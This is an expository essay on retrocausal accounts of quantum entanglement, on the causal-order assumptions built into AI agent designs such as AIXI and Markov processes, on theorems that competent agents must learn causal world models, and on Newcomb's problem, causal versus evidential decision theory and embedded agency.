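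Their model of entanglement is an urn full of five-cornered tiles, each with five bits that record one run of an experiment. A source randomly produces one of two kinds of entangled pair, and the bit C records which. Alice and Bob each choose randomly between two measurements, recorded as a and b, and get the results A and B. If they choose the same measurement, their results are always equal when C = 0 and always opposite when C = 1. So A + B + C must be even whenever a = b, and everything else is random. This rule allows 24 of the 32 combinations of five bits.

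| Measurements | Results | Tiles with C = 0 | Tiles with C = 1 | Whole urn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Equal | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Same | Opposite | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Different | Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Different | Opposite | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last column shows no correlation between Alice's side and Bob's. To find one, someone could draw the tiles one at a time and discard those with C = 1. Suppose the seventeenth tile survives, with equal measurements and two results of 0. If Alice's result on that tile had been 1, Bob's would not necessarily have been 1 too. It could have stayed at 0, because the tile might instead have had C = 1 and been discarded. The correlation among the surviving tiles is a statistical artefact, like the one among the college's students.

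Suppose the experimenter sets the source to C = 0 before every run. The urn then contains the same kinds of tiles, with the same frequencies, as the pile that survived before. But no tile could have had C = 1, so a different result for Alice would have meant a different result for Bob. Fixing the initial state in advance turns the artefact into a dependence that supports claims about what would have happened.

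Price and Wharton argue that this happens whenever a physicist prepares an entangled pair. In everyday reasoning, people hold the initial state fixed without noticing. Price and Wharton trace both this habit and the ability to prepare initial states to the past hypothesis. Seeing the full urn requires imagining a universe with the same laws but no orderly beginning, where experiments come together only by chance and every initial state is equally likely. Roger Penrose estimated that the actual beginning picks out about one part in 10^(10^123) of the possibilities. In the imagined universe, the tiles would show correlations only to someone who sorted them afterwards. The argument also applies to the correlations in Bell's theorem, for which the source needs four possible initial states and C needs two bits.

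In some real experiments, the selection comes last. Two sources each emit an entangled pair. Alice measures one particle from the first pair, and Bob measures one from the second. A device then measures the two remaining particles together, with four possible results. If physicists sort the runs by this last result, Alice's and Bob's records show Bell's correlations within each group, although their particles never met. Several philosophers and physicists have concluded that these correlations are due to selection bias, because if Alice had done something different, the last result might have changed and moved the run to another group.

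In 2004 Gary Horowitz and Juan Maldacena proposed that the end of space and time inside a black hole acts like such a measurement but allows only one result. A run could then never move to another group, and a change on Alice's side would have to show up on Bob's. They needed this dependence to explain how information gets out of a black hole. *W as the Edge of a Wedge* (Price 2024) sets out the comparison in four cases.

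| | State where the particles meet can vary | State where the particles meet is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| They meet at a final measurement | The normal case | Perhaps only in black holes |
| They meet at the source | Perhaps only without an orderly beginning | The normal case |

The comparison makes a good case that the dependence between distant results is reliable because the initial state is fixed. It explains much less about why the tiles obey their rule. In the urn, they obey it because Price and Wharton put in tiles that do. For the five-bit version, a coin and two messages from the source would be enough to produce such tiles, but no ordinary device of that sort can produce the tiles for Bell's correlations.

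Price and Wharton admit that their proposal doesn't explain why classical systems never show correlations like Bell's. People control the initial states of classical systems too, and the past hypothesis applies to ripples on a pond as much as to photons. The proposal also doesn't explain why the quantum correlations aren't even stronger. Some forms of entanglement, such as the effect in which two identical photons meet at a half-silvered mirror and leave together, don't yet fit the scheme. Price and Wharton suspect that a full answer will need a retrocausal mechanism.

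### Choosing in such a world

A constraint can change what is worth doing. Suppose a fairy godmother truthfully tells Holly as a child that the college will admit her, for either her grades or her athletics. Holly can then ensure good grades by skipping athletics practice. Price and Wharton give another version, in which a traveller and Death each choose independently between Damascus and Aleppo. Normally, the traveller may escape by choosing the city Death does not. If Fate has fixed that they will meet, the traveller's choice determines where Death goes, so the traveller can't escape by choosing either city.

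Nobody knows of a constraint on the future that works like this, except in stories and perhaps in black holes. Constraints on the past are everywhere, but entanglement gives people no comparable control. Whatever Alice chooses to measure, half of Bob's results are 0 and half are 1, both among the tiles with C = 0 and among those with C = 1. In the full urn, C is also 0 on half the tiles, whatever either of them measures. So Alice can't use her choice of measurement to send a message to Bob, or to someone who read C at the source before she chose. Her result does make a difference, but she can't control it. If she could, and the source was set to C = 0, she could send Bob one bit in every run, and he could read it by making the same measurement.

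In quantum theory generally, the probabilities for an earlier measurement never depend on what someone chooses to do later. Retrocausal theories that reproduce these probabilities therefore also forbid messages to the past. Price and Wharton also leave open why nature should have this property.

Wharton's four-site example shows why a retrocausal theory must prevent anyone from reading its hidden values. Someone who could read sites 2 and 3 in a thousand copies would find that they agree about 556 times if nobody was going to add site 4, and about 610 times if somebody was. That difference is large enough that whoever decides whether to add site 4 could usually send a message back to the reader.

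The double-slit experiment suggests how a later event could help determine an earlier one without giving anyone advance knowledge of the later event. When single photons pass through two slits and lenses then focus each slit on its own detector, every photon seems to have come through one slit. When the photons fall on a screen instead, they build up an interference pattern, as if each had come through both. On Wharton's account, the equipment beyond the slits helps determine what happened at the slits. But anyone who put a detector at the slits to find out early would be running a different experiment, with different probabilities, and would learn nothing about what equipment came later.

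The ordinary rule of holding the past fixed when making a decision would then need only a small correction. The rule would be safe for anything that had left a record the decision-maker could consult, but it could fail for details that nobody had observed, which matches Price's earlier account of deliberation. The correction would make almost no practical difference, because the probabilities of everything the decision-maker could observe would be the same as in ordinary quantum theory.

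Price describes a case on the border between the two. A source emits one of four entangled states at random, and a device stores which one, but produces no readable record until Alice and Bob have made their measurements. If their choices could affect what the device later shows, those choices could also affect which state the source emitted. Price leaves open whether such an experiment has a definite answer, and his argument needs only the possibility.

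## What does an agent gain by assuming a causal world?

People hold the past fixed when they make decisions, and standard designs for artificial agents do the same. Designers rarely defend this assumption as a claim about physics, but it greatly reduces the data and computation needed for learning and planning. Since 2024, several researchers have proved that in a causally ordered world, an agent must learn how the world works to succeed at a wide enough range of tasks.

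### Order in the standard designs

The simplest common setting is a controlled Markov process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function

P(s′ | s, a)

which gives the probability that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. As a causal model, it gives each state two parents, the previous state and the action that the agent took in it. Parents always come one step earlier, as in Conway's Game of Life, so the graph has no loops. The process need not be local in space, because a single state can describe the whole environment.

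The computer scientist Marcus Hutter removed most of these restrictions in AIXI, an idealised agent. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes how the agent acts in each cycle and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. AIXI doesn't know which computable environment it is in, so it considers every program that could turn its actions into percepts. A program that is ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so simpler environments count for more, and AIXI drops a program once its output conflicts with the percepts received so far. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but it serves as a standard for what an agent could do with unlimited computing power.

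AIXI's programs can be almost anything, but they must all be chronological. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) defines this to mean that the percepts at any time do not depend on future actions. Write ν(e_1 … e_t | a_1 … a_t) for the probability that an environment ν produces the percepts e_1 to e_t when the agent takes the actions a_1 to a_t. The condition is then

ν(e_1 … e_(t−1) | a_1 … a_(t−1)) = Σ ν(e_1 … e_t | a_1 … a_t)

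where the sum runs over all possible values of the last percept, e_t. The left side doesn't mention the action a_t. The probabilities of the earlier percepts must therefore be the same whatever the agent does at time t. (The version for AIXI has ≥ instead of =, because a program may stop producing output.)

For example, the condition rules out a screen that shows at step 1 which button the agent will press at step 2. On the right side of the equation, the probability that the screen shows "left" would be 1 if the agent then presses left and 0 if it presses right, and the single number on the left side can't equal both. The condition also rules out Wharton's four-site example if the agent could read the middle sites before deciding whether to add the last one. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe a machine that satisfies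 the condition by construction, because it reads the actions only up to time t before producing the percept for time t.

In a chronological environment, percepts may depend on the entire past, so an action at the first step could have its only effect a million steps later. The chronological condition applies only to what passes between the agent and the environment. A program could search for a consistent history of Yudkowsky's looped grid, show it to the agent one tick at a time, and still count as chronological as long as the agent could only watch. If the agent could set the looped cell at tick 3, what it had seen at tick 2 would depend on that choice, and the condition would fail.

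AIXI's models include no causes for its actions. They treat the environment as a rule that produces percepts from given actions and assign no probabilities to the actions themselves, so every action works as an intervention from outside. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without being part of the game. This separation causes trouble if the agent is part of the world it reasons about.

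These assumptions give AIXI a strong guarantee about learning. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) shows that if the true environment is chronological and computable, and its shortest program has K bits, then the expected squared errors in AIXI's predictions add up to at most K × ln 2, however long the agent lives. For an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, that limit is about 693. The guarantee does not apply to an environment that isn't chronological, because AIXI gives such environments no weight.

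### Planning from the last step

The condition also lets an agent plan backwards. Suppose a fair coin lies under a cup. The agent must call heads or tails, and a correct call earns 4 points. Before calling, it may give up 1 point to look at the coin. The agent plans the call first. It can earn 4 points if it has looked, but either call earns only 2 on average if it hasn't. Looking therefore leaves it with 4 − 1 = 3 points, compared with an average of 2 for not looking, so it should look.

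In general, let h be the history so far and V(h) the most total reward that the agent can expect from there. Then

V(h) = max Σ P(e | h, a) × V(h, a, e)

where the sum runs over the possible next percepts e and the maximum is over the actions a. At the end, V is just the reward collected, and each earlier value follows from later ones. Hutter notes that the averaging and maximising must alternate in chronological order, as they do when a program searches through the moves of a game.

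Now suppose the coin always shows the opposite of what the agent will call. An agent that has seen heads would still calculate that calling heads earns 4 points. But if it called heads, the coin would have been tails, and it would never have seen heads. Like the loop that flips its bit, the plan "call what you see" has no consistent history. The agent can't treat what it saw as settled while it compares the calls, so it can't use the formula.

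When the condition holds, the call does not affect the chance of having seen heads, so the agent can work out its best call after heads separately from its best call after tails. Over many steps, this means much less computation. With two actions, two percepts and 20 steps, an agent has 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, situations to plan for. It has two options in each, so there are 2^1,048,575 complete plans, a number with more than 315,000 digits. Without the condition, the agent might have to compare whole plans. With it, the agent can work backwards and only has to go through 4^20 histories, about 1.1 trillion.

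The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. In a controlled Markov process, the future depends on the past only through the current state, so the agent needs just one value for each state at each step. With 20 states, five actions and 20 steps, there are 10^40 histories, but calculating the values backward from the last step takes only 20 × 20 × 5 × 20 = 40,000 multiplications.

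AIXI has no such shortcut, because its environments may depend on the whole history. Veness and colleagues approximated AIXI by sampling possible futures and using a much smaller class of models, all still chronological. Hutter reports that the resulting agent learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without knowing the rules in advance.

### Few parents

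Causal models also reduce how much an agent has to learn. Thirty yes-or-no variables have 2^30 combinations of values. Specifying an unrestricted distribution over them takes 2^30 - 1, or 1,073,741,823, numbers, because the probabilities add up to 1 and the last one follows from the rest. If each variable in a causal model has at most three parents, it needs at most eight numbers, one for each combination of its parents' values, so the whole model needs at most 240.

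The smaller model needs far less evidence. Suppose the agent has 10,000 complete records of the thirty variables. The unrestricted distribution has more than 100,000 combinations for every record, so the agent has seen almost none of them. In the causal model, each record provides evidence about one number for each of the thirty variables, so each of the 240 numbers can be estimated from 1,250 records on average.

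This saving comes from the missing arrows, not from the order alone, and the arrows don't always have to point from cause to effect. In a chain where each variable causes the next, reversing the arrows gives a model that needs just as few numbers. The causal direction helps when several causes share an effect. Three independent causes and one effect need 3 + 8 = 11 numbers. Once the effect is known, the causes are in general no longer independent, so a model that starts with the effect needs arrows to each variable from all those before it. That model needs 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 numbers, as many as one with no restrictions.

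### When one mechanism changes

An agent that only has to predict an unchanging world often doesn't need the direction of the arrows, but it does when part of the world changes. If one of the thirty variables starts to respond differently to its parents, an agent with the causal model has to relearn at most eight numbers and can keep the other 232. In the unrestricted distribution, the same change could alter all billion or so numbers.

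The lawn with the sprinkler shows how knowledge carries over when conditions change. If the town bans sprinklers, someone with the causal model changes only the rule for the sprinkler, which now never runs. Before seeing any mornings under the ban, they can use the old rules for rain and grass to predict a 27% chance of wet grass, the same as when the neighbour turned the sprinkler off. They can also infer that wet grass now always means it rained, although before the ban it had rained on only 46% of the mornings with wet grass.

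Someone who relied on the old records of mornings without sprinkling would expect 39% instead, and someone who had the causal arrows backwards would expect the ban to bring more rain. Both would have made accurate predictions before the ban.

The gain depends on the other rules staying the same. If a drought led the town to ban sprinklers, it would also rain less often, and the model would need two changes instead of one. An agent that assumed only one rule had changed would be confident but mistaken.

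### Reading a model off an agent's choices

A causal model can be necessary to an agent as well as useful. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that in a certain setting, any agent that does well enough under a large enough set of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. *Math for AI safety* (2026) contrasts such an agent with a thermostat, which holds a room's temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay fixed. If someone swapped the wires of the heater and the cooler, the thermostat would keep cooling a cold room. An agent that continued to succeed after such changes would have to keep track of which mechanism does what.

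In Richens and Everitt's setting, an agent observes some variables and makes one decision, and its reward depends on that decision and on the environment. Its regret is the difference between the best possible policy's expected reward and its own. The researchers tell the agent which intervention they have made and see what it decides. An intervention may set a variable, flip it or shift it by a fixed amount, and may also hide some of the agent's observations. The researchers also use mixtures of interventions, in which one is chosen at random.

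A bet on the lawn shows how decisions can reveal a model. The agent has to bet on whether the grass is wet without seeing anything, and it knows that someone will either soak the grass, with probability q, or turn the sprinkler off. With the sprinkler turned off, the grass is wet 27% of the time. The agent should therefore bet on "wet" if

q + (1 − q) × 0.27 > 1/2

which means that q must be greater than about 31.5%. If we raise q from zero and see the agent change its bet at that point, we can solve the equation and find that its choices fit a 27% chance of wet grass. An agent that confused turning the sprinkler off with seeing it off would use 39% instead and change its bet at about 18%. Just above 18%, it would win about 40% of its bets when it could have won 60%. So an agent with low regret across all values of q must have the effect of the intervention about right.

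Richens and Everitt show that enough tests of this kind determine the whole causal model of the variables that influence the reward, including the arrows and the probabilities. The model is exact if the agent is optimal. If the agent has small regret, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and some weak arrows may be missing. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret. In simulations with 1,000 random environments, they recovered causal models from agents' decisions and measured how the errors changed with regret.

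The theorem holds for almost all environments, with a few finely balanced exceptions. For example, a variable might change how much the reward varies without changing its average. An agent that cares only about the average would never need to know about that variable, so no one could learn about the variable from the agent's choices.

The result has two demanding conditions. The agent must cope with every mixture of these interventions, including interventions on variables it can't observe, and its decision must not affect the environment in any way that changes its reward. An agent that only makes predictions meets the second condition, but most agents that act in the world don't. In 2025, Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result to decisions that affect the reward through the environment.

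### Many goals in one world

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar theorem for agents that act step by step. The goal varies instead of the environment, which is a controlled Markov process with finitely many states. The agent sees the full state and can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several such sequences. One sequence might be to clean the kitchen, then clean the living room, then return to the charger. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal with up to n sub-goals, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

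From such an agent's choices alone, one can calculate an estimate of every transition probability. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose an agent can handle 101 sub-goals with a failure rate of 10%, and a transition happens half the time. The error bound is the square root of 0.5/90, or about 0.075, so the estimated probability must lie between 0.425 and 0.575.

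The proof uses bets again. To estimate how often pressing a button in a certain state opens a door, one gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can take one action and then press the button 50 times with the door opening at most k times, or take a different first action and have the door open more than k times in 50 presses. Either way takes 101 sub-goals, one for the first action and two for each press (returning to the right state and getting the right result). The first action shows which result the agent is betting on. One then raises k until the agent switches, and the estimate is that value of k divided by 50.

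If the door opens half the time, the chance of at most 24 openings is about 44% and of more than 24 about 56%. An agent with a failure rate of 10% must choose an option with at least 90% of the best available chance, which here means about 50%, so it has to bet on "more than 24". When the threshold k is 25, the two chances are reversed and it has to bet on "at most 25". It therefore switches at 25, and the estimate is 0.5, with no error. The general bound is looser because it covers every case.

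Even an agent that often fails must know a lot if its goals are long enough. An agent that fails 90% of the time but can handle 901 sub-goals has the same error bound, 0.075, as one that fails 10% of the time with 101 sub-goals. But for a transition that happens once in a thousand attempts, the second agent could be wrong by about 0.0047, nearly five times the true probability, so an agent can be reliable by this standard and still know almost nothing about rare accidents.

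Agents with only immediate goals don't need a model. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent only has to reach a desired state on its next step, we can learn nothing about the size of any transition probability from its choices, even if they are perfect. Such an agent only has to know which action is best. If one button opens a door 90% of the time and another 80%, the agent presses the first, just as it would if the figures were 20% and 10%.

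They tested their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from records of random behaviour, and those with longer records could handle longer goals. The average error in the recovered probabilities fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the goals, as the theorem's bound does. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, so the method seems to work under weaker conditions than the proof requires. But the environment was far smaller than any outside a laboratory.

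The recovered model describes what happens after each action, so it captures the effects of interventions, at least those the agent can make itself. It doesn't generally show how variables in the same state affect each other. If each state records both the rain and the sprinkler on one morning, the transition function is consistent with a causal arrow in either direction between them. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new goals takes less causal knowledge than coping with changes to the environment. They make no claim about how an agent uses the model. The agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the transition probabilities, but the agent need not plan with them.

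### Average success and hidden conditions

Limiting the failure rate on every goal is a strong requirement. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only low average regret and also allows agents to randomize their choices. If one bet wins 75% of the time and the other 25%, an agent that picks the worse bet with probability w falls short of the best result by a fraction of 2w/3, so a 10% shortfall means it picks the worse bet 15% of the time. Low regret therefore means that the agent usually bets correctly when one bet is much more likely to win, and its bets again give estimates of the transition probabilities. The resulting bound is weaker, because an agent that does well on average may know nothing about a few transitions, so part of the possible error remains however long the goals are.

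Nayebi also considers agents that see only part of the state. Different hidden dynamics can then produce the same observations, so an agent's success doesn't generally determine what the hidden dynamics are. But if two histories call for different bets, and the difference matters enough, the agent's memory must distinguish them.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues distinguish three levels of causal knowledge: prediction (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactuals (imagining). Nayebi proves that when an agent sees the full state, the approximate effects of its actions can be inferred from its choices, which is the level of intervention. Richens and Everitt reach the same level. Nayebi also proves that even perfect knowledge of these effects is generally not enough to determine counterfactuals, except in a deterministic environment, where the state and the action fix what happens next.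 Suppose that two treatments each cure half of all patients. In one world, the same patients respond to both treatments, and in another, each patient responds to exactly one. Giving either treatment has the same effects in both worlds. But if the first treatment has failed, the other would have worked only in the second world. No choice between treatments for new patients can reveal which world the agent is in.

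Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, drop a different assumption of Richens and Everitt's theorem, that the agent knows which intervention has taken place. Their agent has to find this out from its own experience. They prove that if two versions of the environment require different actions in the same state, a nearly optimal agent must have different memories in the two versions when it reaches that state. This alone doesn't amount to a causal model, because a single bit could be enough to tell the versions apart. But they also show that if the memory is good enough to predict the agent's success at a range of simple test goals, it contains enough information to reconstruct the effects of each action in the current state. This result therefore also reaches the level of intervention, though they don't claim anything about counterfactuals.

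The experiment uses a corridor that leads to a fork, with a goal at the end of the upper or the lower arm. In half of the episodes, the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. An agent can discover this only by trying one of them and seeing which way it moves, then turning back if necessary. After training, the researchers tried to work out from each agent's internal state at the fork whether the controls were swapped and where the agent would move next.

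| Agent | Reaches its goal | Swap identified on return to the fork | Wrong predictions of next position: with internal state / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 50% | 28% / 28% |
| Last three steps | 88% | 97% | 33% / 47% |
| Recurrent network, sees positions | 75% | 97% | 17% / 46% |
| Recurrent network, sees positions and its own actions | 78% | 100% | 28% / 48% |

On the first visit to the fork, the researchers could identify the swap only 48% of the time for all four agents. This is no better than guessing, as expected, since the corridor contains no clue. An agent that always picked an arm at random would reach its goal half the time. The agent without memory did worse because it often hesitated at the fork until time ran out. A recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step, succeeded only 78% of the time even when told about the swap, so some of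 the failures must have come from the training rather than missing information.

### What the proofs take for granted

All of these theorems assume an ordered environment. Richens and Everitt define the environment as an acyclic causal model, and they allow an intervention to give a variable new parents only if this creates no loop. In the other three papers, the next state depends on the current state and action, and never on later ones. The researchers prove that a competent agent in such an environment must have learned its details, but they don't show that the actual world has such an order.

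Recovering a model from an agent doesn't show that the agent's world has fixed transition probabilities. The method of Richens and colleagues uses only the agent's choices, and calculates probabilities from the points at which the agent switches bets. It would produce a table of transition probabilities for any agent that chose between the bets, even one whose world had no fixed transition probabilities. The table is guaranteed to be accurate only if the world is a controlled Markov process.

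Competence and knowledge might well be connected in a world without a causal order too, but the knowledge would be different. In Baumeler and Wolf's three laboratories, for example, an agent that had to predict the inputs for every choice of operations would need to learn the rule that connects the laboratories, and no acyclic graph of the laboratories can represent that rule.

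## When does the causal assumption mislead an agent?

Standard agent designs assume that the world has a causal order and that the agent's actions come from outside it. The second assumption can mislead an agent even when the first is true. A person's choice has causes, and anyone who knows those causes can prepare for the choice before the person makes it.

### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the standard example in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take that box alone, and has left it empty otherwise. The agent knows all of this except what the predictor expected.

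*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) restates Nozick's two arguments, both of which seem valid. One is that people who take only the opaque box usually find a million dollars in it, while people who take both boxes usually find it empty, so the agent should take only the opaque box. The other is that the million is already in the box or it isn't, and taking both boxes brings $1,000 more in either case, so the agent should take both.

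Suppose that the predictor is right with probability p, whichever choice the agent makes. Conditional on each choice, the expected winnings are

one box: p × 1,000,000

both boxes: (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking one box is better if p is greater than 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss. If she is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth $990,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000. The second argument doesn't use p. If m is the chance that the opaque box is full, taking one box is worth m × $1,000,000 on average and taking both is worth $1,000 more.

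Each argument has a theory behind it. An agent that follows evidential decision theory treats its own action as evidence about the world and chooses the action that would be the best news. An agent that follows causal decision theory chooses the action with the best effects, and calculates those effects as an intervention. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write the two rules for an action a, a result e and a hidden state s, which here is the content of the opaque box:

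evidential: P(e | a) = Σ P(e | s, a) × P(s | a)

causal: P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(e | s, a) × P(s)

Both sums run over the hidden states. The rules differ only in whether the action changes the agent's beliefs about the hidden state.

### An arrow into the action

Newcomb's problem has an ordinary acyclic causal graph. The agent's disposition, meaning whatever in its brain or program leads it to choose as it does, causes both the prediction and the act, so the two are correlated. The prediction determines what is in the opaque box, and the box's content and the act together determine the winnings.

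An agent that treats its act as coming from outside the world leaves out the arrow from its disposition to its act. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem half of all players take one box and the predictor is right 99% of the time. Such an agent thinks the opaque box has a 50% chance of being full whatever it does, so it takes both boxes and expects $501,000. Players who take both boxes actually average $11,000. Cutting the arrow from the rain to the sprinkler was correct because the neighbour turned the sprinkler on independently of the weather, but nobody sets the agent's act independently of its disposition.

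This mistake doesn't show that taking both boxes is irrational. An agent that knows it will take both can correctly forecast winnings of $11,000, and also that taking one box would have brought it only $10,000, because that box is probably empty. Causal theorists can therefore accept the full graph as a description of what happens, and claim only that an agent should cut the arrow when deciding what to do.

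They can also agree that a different disposition would have been more profitable. Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. A causal agent signs if the predictor has not yet made her prediction. The contract makes taking one box better by $1,000, the predictor foresees that the agent will do so, and at 99% accuracy the agent ends up with $690,000 on average. An evidential agent would have taken one box anyway, so it saves the fee. A commenter on *can you control the past* points out that a causal agent able to rewrite its own decision rule would fix only part of the problem. It would take one box if the prediction came after the change, but both if the prediction came before, even if the predictor had foreseen the change.

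A predictor's accuracy alone isn't enough to create the problem. If a player takes one box 99% of the time and everyone knows it, a predictor who fills the box at random 99% of the time will be right in about 98% of cases, but the player's choice will give no evidence about what is in the box. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, analyses a predictor who estimates the chance that the player will take one box and then fills the box with that probability. Even evidential reasoning favours taking both boxes if the predictor knows no more than the player, but it favours taking one if she knows much more. For a player who thinks both choices equally likely, the switch to one box comes when the predictor's estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points.

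Everitt and colleagues think this structure is fairly common, because employers try to predict whether employees will be trustworthy and parents try to predict what their children will do. An artificial agent may be easier to predict than a person, since someone else may have its source code.

### The best case for each theory

The usual argument for evidential decision theory in Newcomb's problem is that its followers get rich. Causal theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that anyone who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than they would have by taking one.

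In an example from Eric Cavalcanti's *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009), Alice can take either a sure $1,000 or one of a million closed boxes. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the box she expects Alice to pick. As a causal theorist, Alice believes that her choice can't affect where the money is, so she gives each box a one-in-a-million chance of containing it and an expected value of $1. She therefore takes the $1,000, even though she would almost certainly become a millionaire if she picked a closed box. She can't defend her choice by saying that the $1,000 is better wherever the money is, because one of the boxes may well contain $1,000,000.

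The case for causal theory is strongest when an action is evidence of something bad but doesn't cause it. In an example that Everitt and colleagues discuss, a parasite makes people fond of cats and also makes them ill, and an agent must decide whether to pet a kitten. Suppose that 10% of people have the parasite, and that 80% of those who have it would pet the kitten, compared with 40% of everyone else. Petting the kitten then raises the probability that the agent has the parasite to 18%, while refusing lowers it to under 4%. If the illness is worth −100 points and petting is worth 1, an evidential agent refuses. But refusing doesn't remove the parasite, so the agent gives up the pleasure of petting the kitten only to avoid bad news.

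Defenders of evidential theory often reply that the parasite can influence a reasoning agent only through what the agent wants. Once the agent notices that it wants to pet the kitten, petting it provides no more evidence about the parasite. This is a good answer in the kitten case, provided the agent knows what it wants. The answer doesn't apply to Newcomb's problem if the predictor can foresee the agent's whole deliberation, so an evidential agent could perhaps pet the kitten and still take one box.

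A causal theorist can also imagine a friend who sees into the opaque box and wants the agent to be rich. Whatever she sees, she hopes the agent will take both boxes. An evidential agent that takes one box therefore acts against the advice it knows a better-informed friend would give.

### A series of choices

Most agents make many choices and learn something after each one. Everitt and colleagues extend causal and evidential decision theory to this case by assuming that a hidden state influences all the agent's actions and percepts. They find two natural ways to extend evidential theory. An agent can treat only its next action as evidence about the hidden state, or it can treat its whole policy as evidence, including what it would do in situations that may never arise.

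Causal theory has only one extension because the next percept has the same probabilities whether the agent intervenes on its next action or on all its future actions. An intervention on a later action cuts the arrow from the hidden state to that action, so it provides no evidence about the hidden state, and it can't affect an earlier percept. The researchers programmed the three rules and got these results.

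| Problem | Evidential, next action | Evidential, whole policy | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| Newcomb with a contract | Doesn't sign, one box | Doesn't sign, one box | Signs, one box |
| Newcomb with a chance to look first | Doesn't look, one box | Doesn't look, one box | Indifferent to looking, both boxes |
| Kitten | Doesn't pet | Doesn't pet | Pets |
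| Kitten with a doctor | Sees the doctor, doesn't pet | Skips the doctor, doesn't pet | Sees the doctor, pets |

In the third problem, an evidential agent prefers not to look inside the opaque box before choosing, even though the information is free. If it looked, its choice would give it no further evidence about what the box contains, so it would take both boxes. A good predictor would foresee this and leave the opaque box empty.

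The two evidential rules differ in the last problem, where a doctor can test for the parasite and remove it for a fee. An agent that treats its whole policy as evidence notes that it would refuse to pet a kitten if it met one, concludes that it probably doesn't have the parasite, and skips the doctor, even though it may never meet a kitten. An agent that considers only its next action sees the doctor. Everitt and colleagues judge a decision rule by how much the agent gains, and by that standard neither theory is right in every case.

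### Learning against a predictor

Many learning programs follow neither theory explicitly. They keep a running estimate of the reward from each action and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied what such programs learn when the results of an action also depend directly on the agent's policy, the probabilities with which it chooses each action. One of their examples is a driverless car. If other drivers learn that cars of this type never take risks, they may cut in front of these cars more often, so a cautious manoeuvre has worse results for a car known to be cautious.

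In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the agent's probabilities but not what it will do on a particular occasion. If the agent takes one box with probability q, one box pays 10q on average and both boxes pay 10q + 5. The average payoff for the whole policy is

q × 10q + (1 − q) × (10q + 5) = 5 + 5q

Always taking one box is the best policy, and it pays 10. But at every value of q, the agent finds that taking both boxes pays 5 more than taking one. If it settles on a policy at all, it will always take both boxes, which pays 5.

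Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A policy is ratifiable if every action it uses is at least as good as any other available to an agent with that policy. If a program has accurate estimates in the long run and stops choosing actions that look worse, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. At least one such policy always exists if the outcomes depend continuously on the agent's probabilities.

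The program may still never reach a ratifiable policy. In Death in Damascus, Death goes to the city where he expects the traveller to be, and in this version he knows only the probability that the traveller will choose each city. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A common type of program takes the action it rates highest except for occasional experiments, so it never mixes two actions equally and must keep switching which one it rates highest. Another common type, the softmax agent, chooses an action with a probability that rises smoothly with the action's rating. Bell and colleagues designed a three-action problem in which the only ratifiable policy is an equal mixture and any softmax agent that comes close to it tends to drift away. They prove that such an agent almost surely never settles on any policy.

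The result for Newcomb's problem depends on what the predictor knows. If she foresees each actual choice with a fixed accuracy, even when the agent is experimenting, the agent's records will show that taking only one box earns more. The agent can then treat its choice as the cause of the money being there, and this mistake does no harm.

### An agent inside its own model

One remedy is for the agent to include itself in its model of the world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why this is difficult. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, so its choice is a fact about that world, and it will make only one choice. If the agent knows that it won't take an action, that action has probability zero, and calculating the probability of an outcome given that action means dividing zero by zero.

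Their example of a worse failure is an agent that can take $5 or $10. It searches for a proof of what it would get in each case, takes the $5 if it finds a proof that doing so pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. Consider the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". If the agent found a proof of this, it would take the $5. The first half would then be true, and the second half would count as true in logic because the agent never takes the $10. So if the statement has a proof, it is true, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, it follows that the statement does have a proof. An agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the $5.

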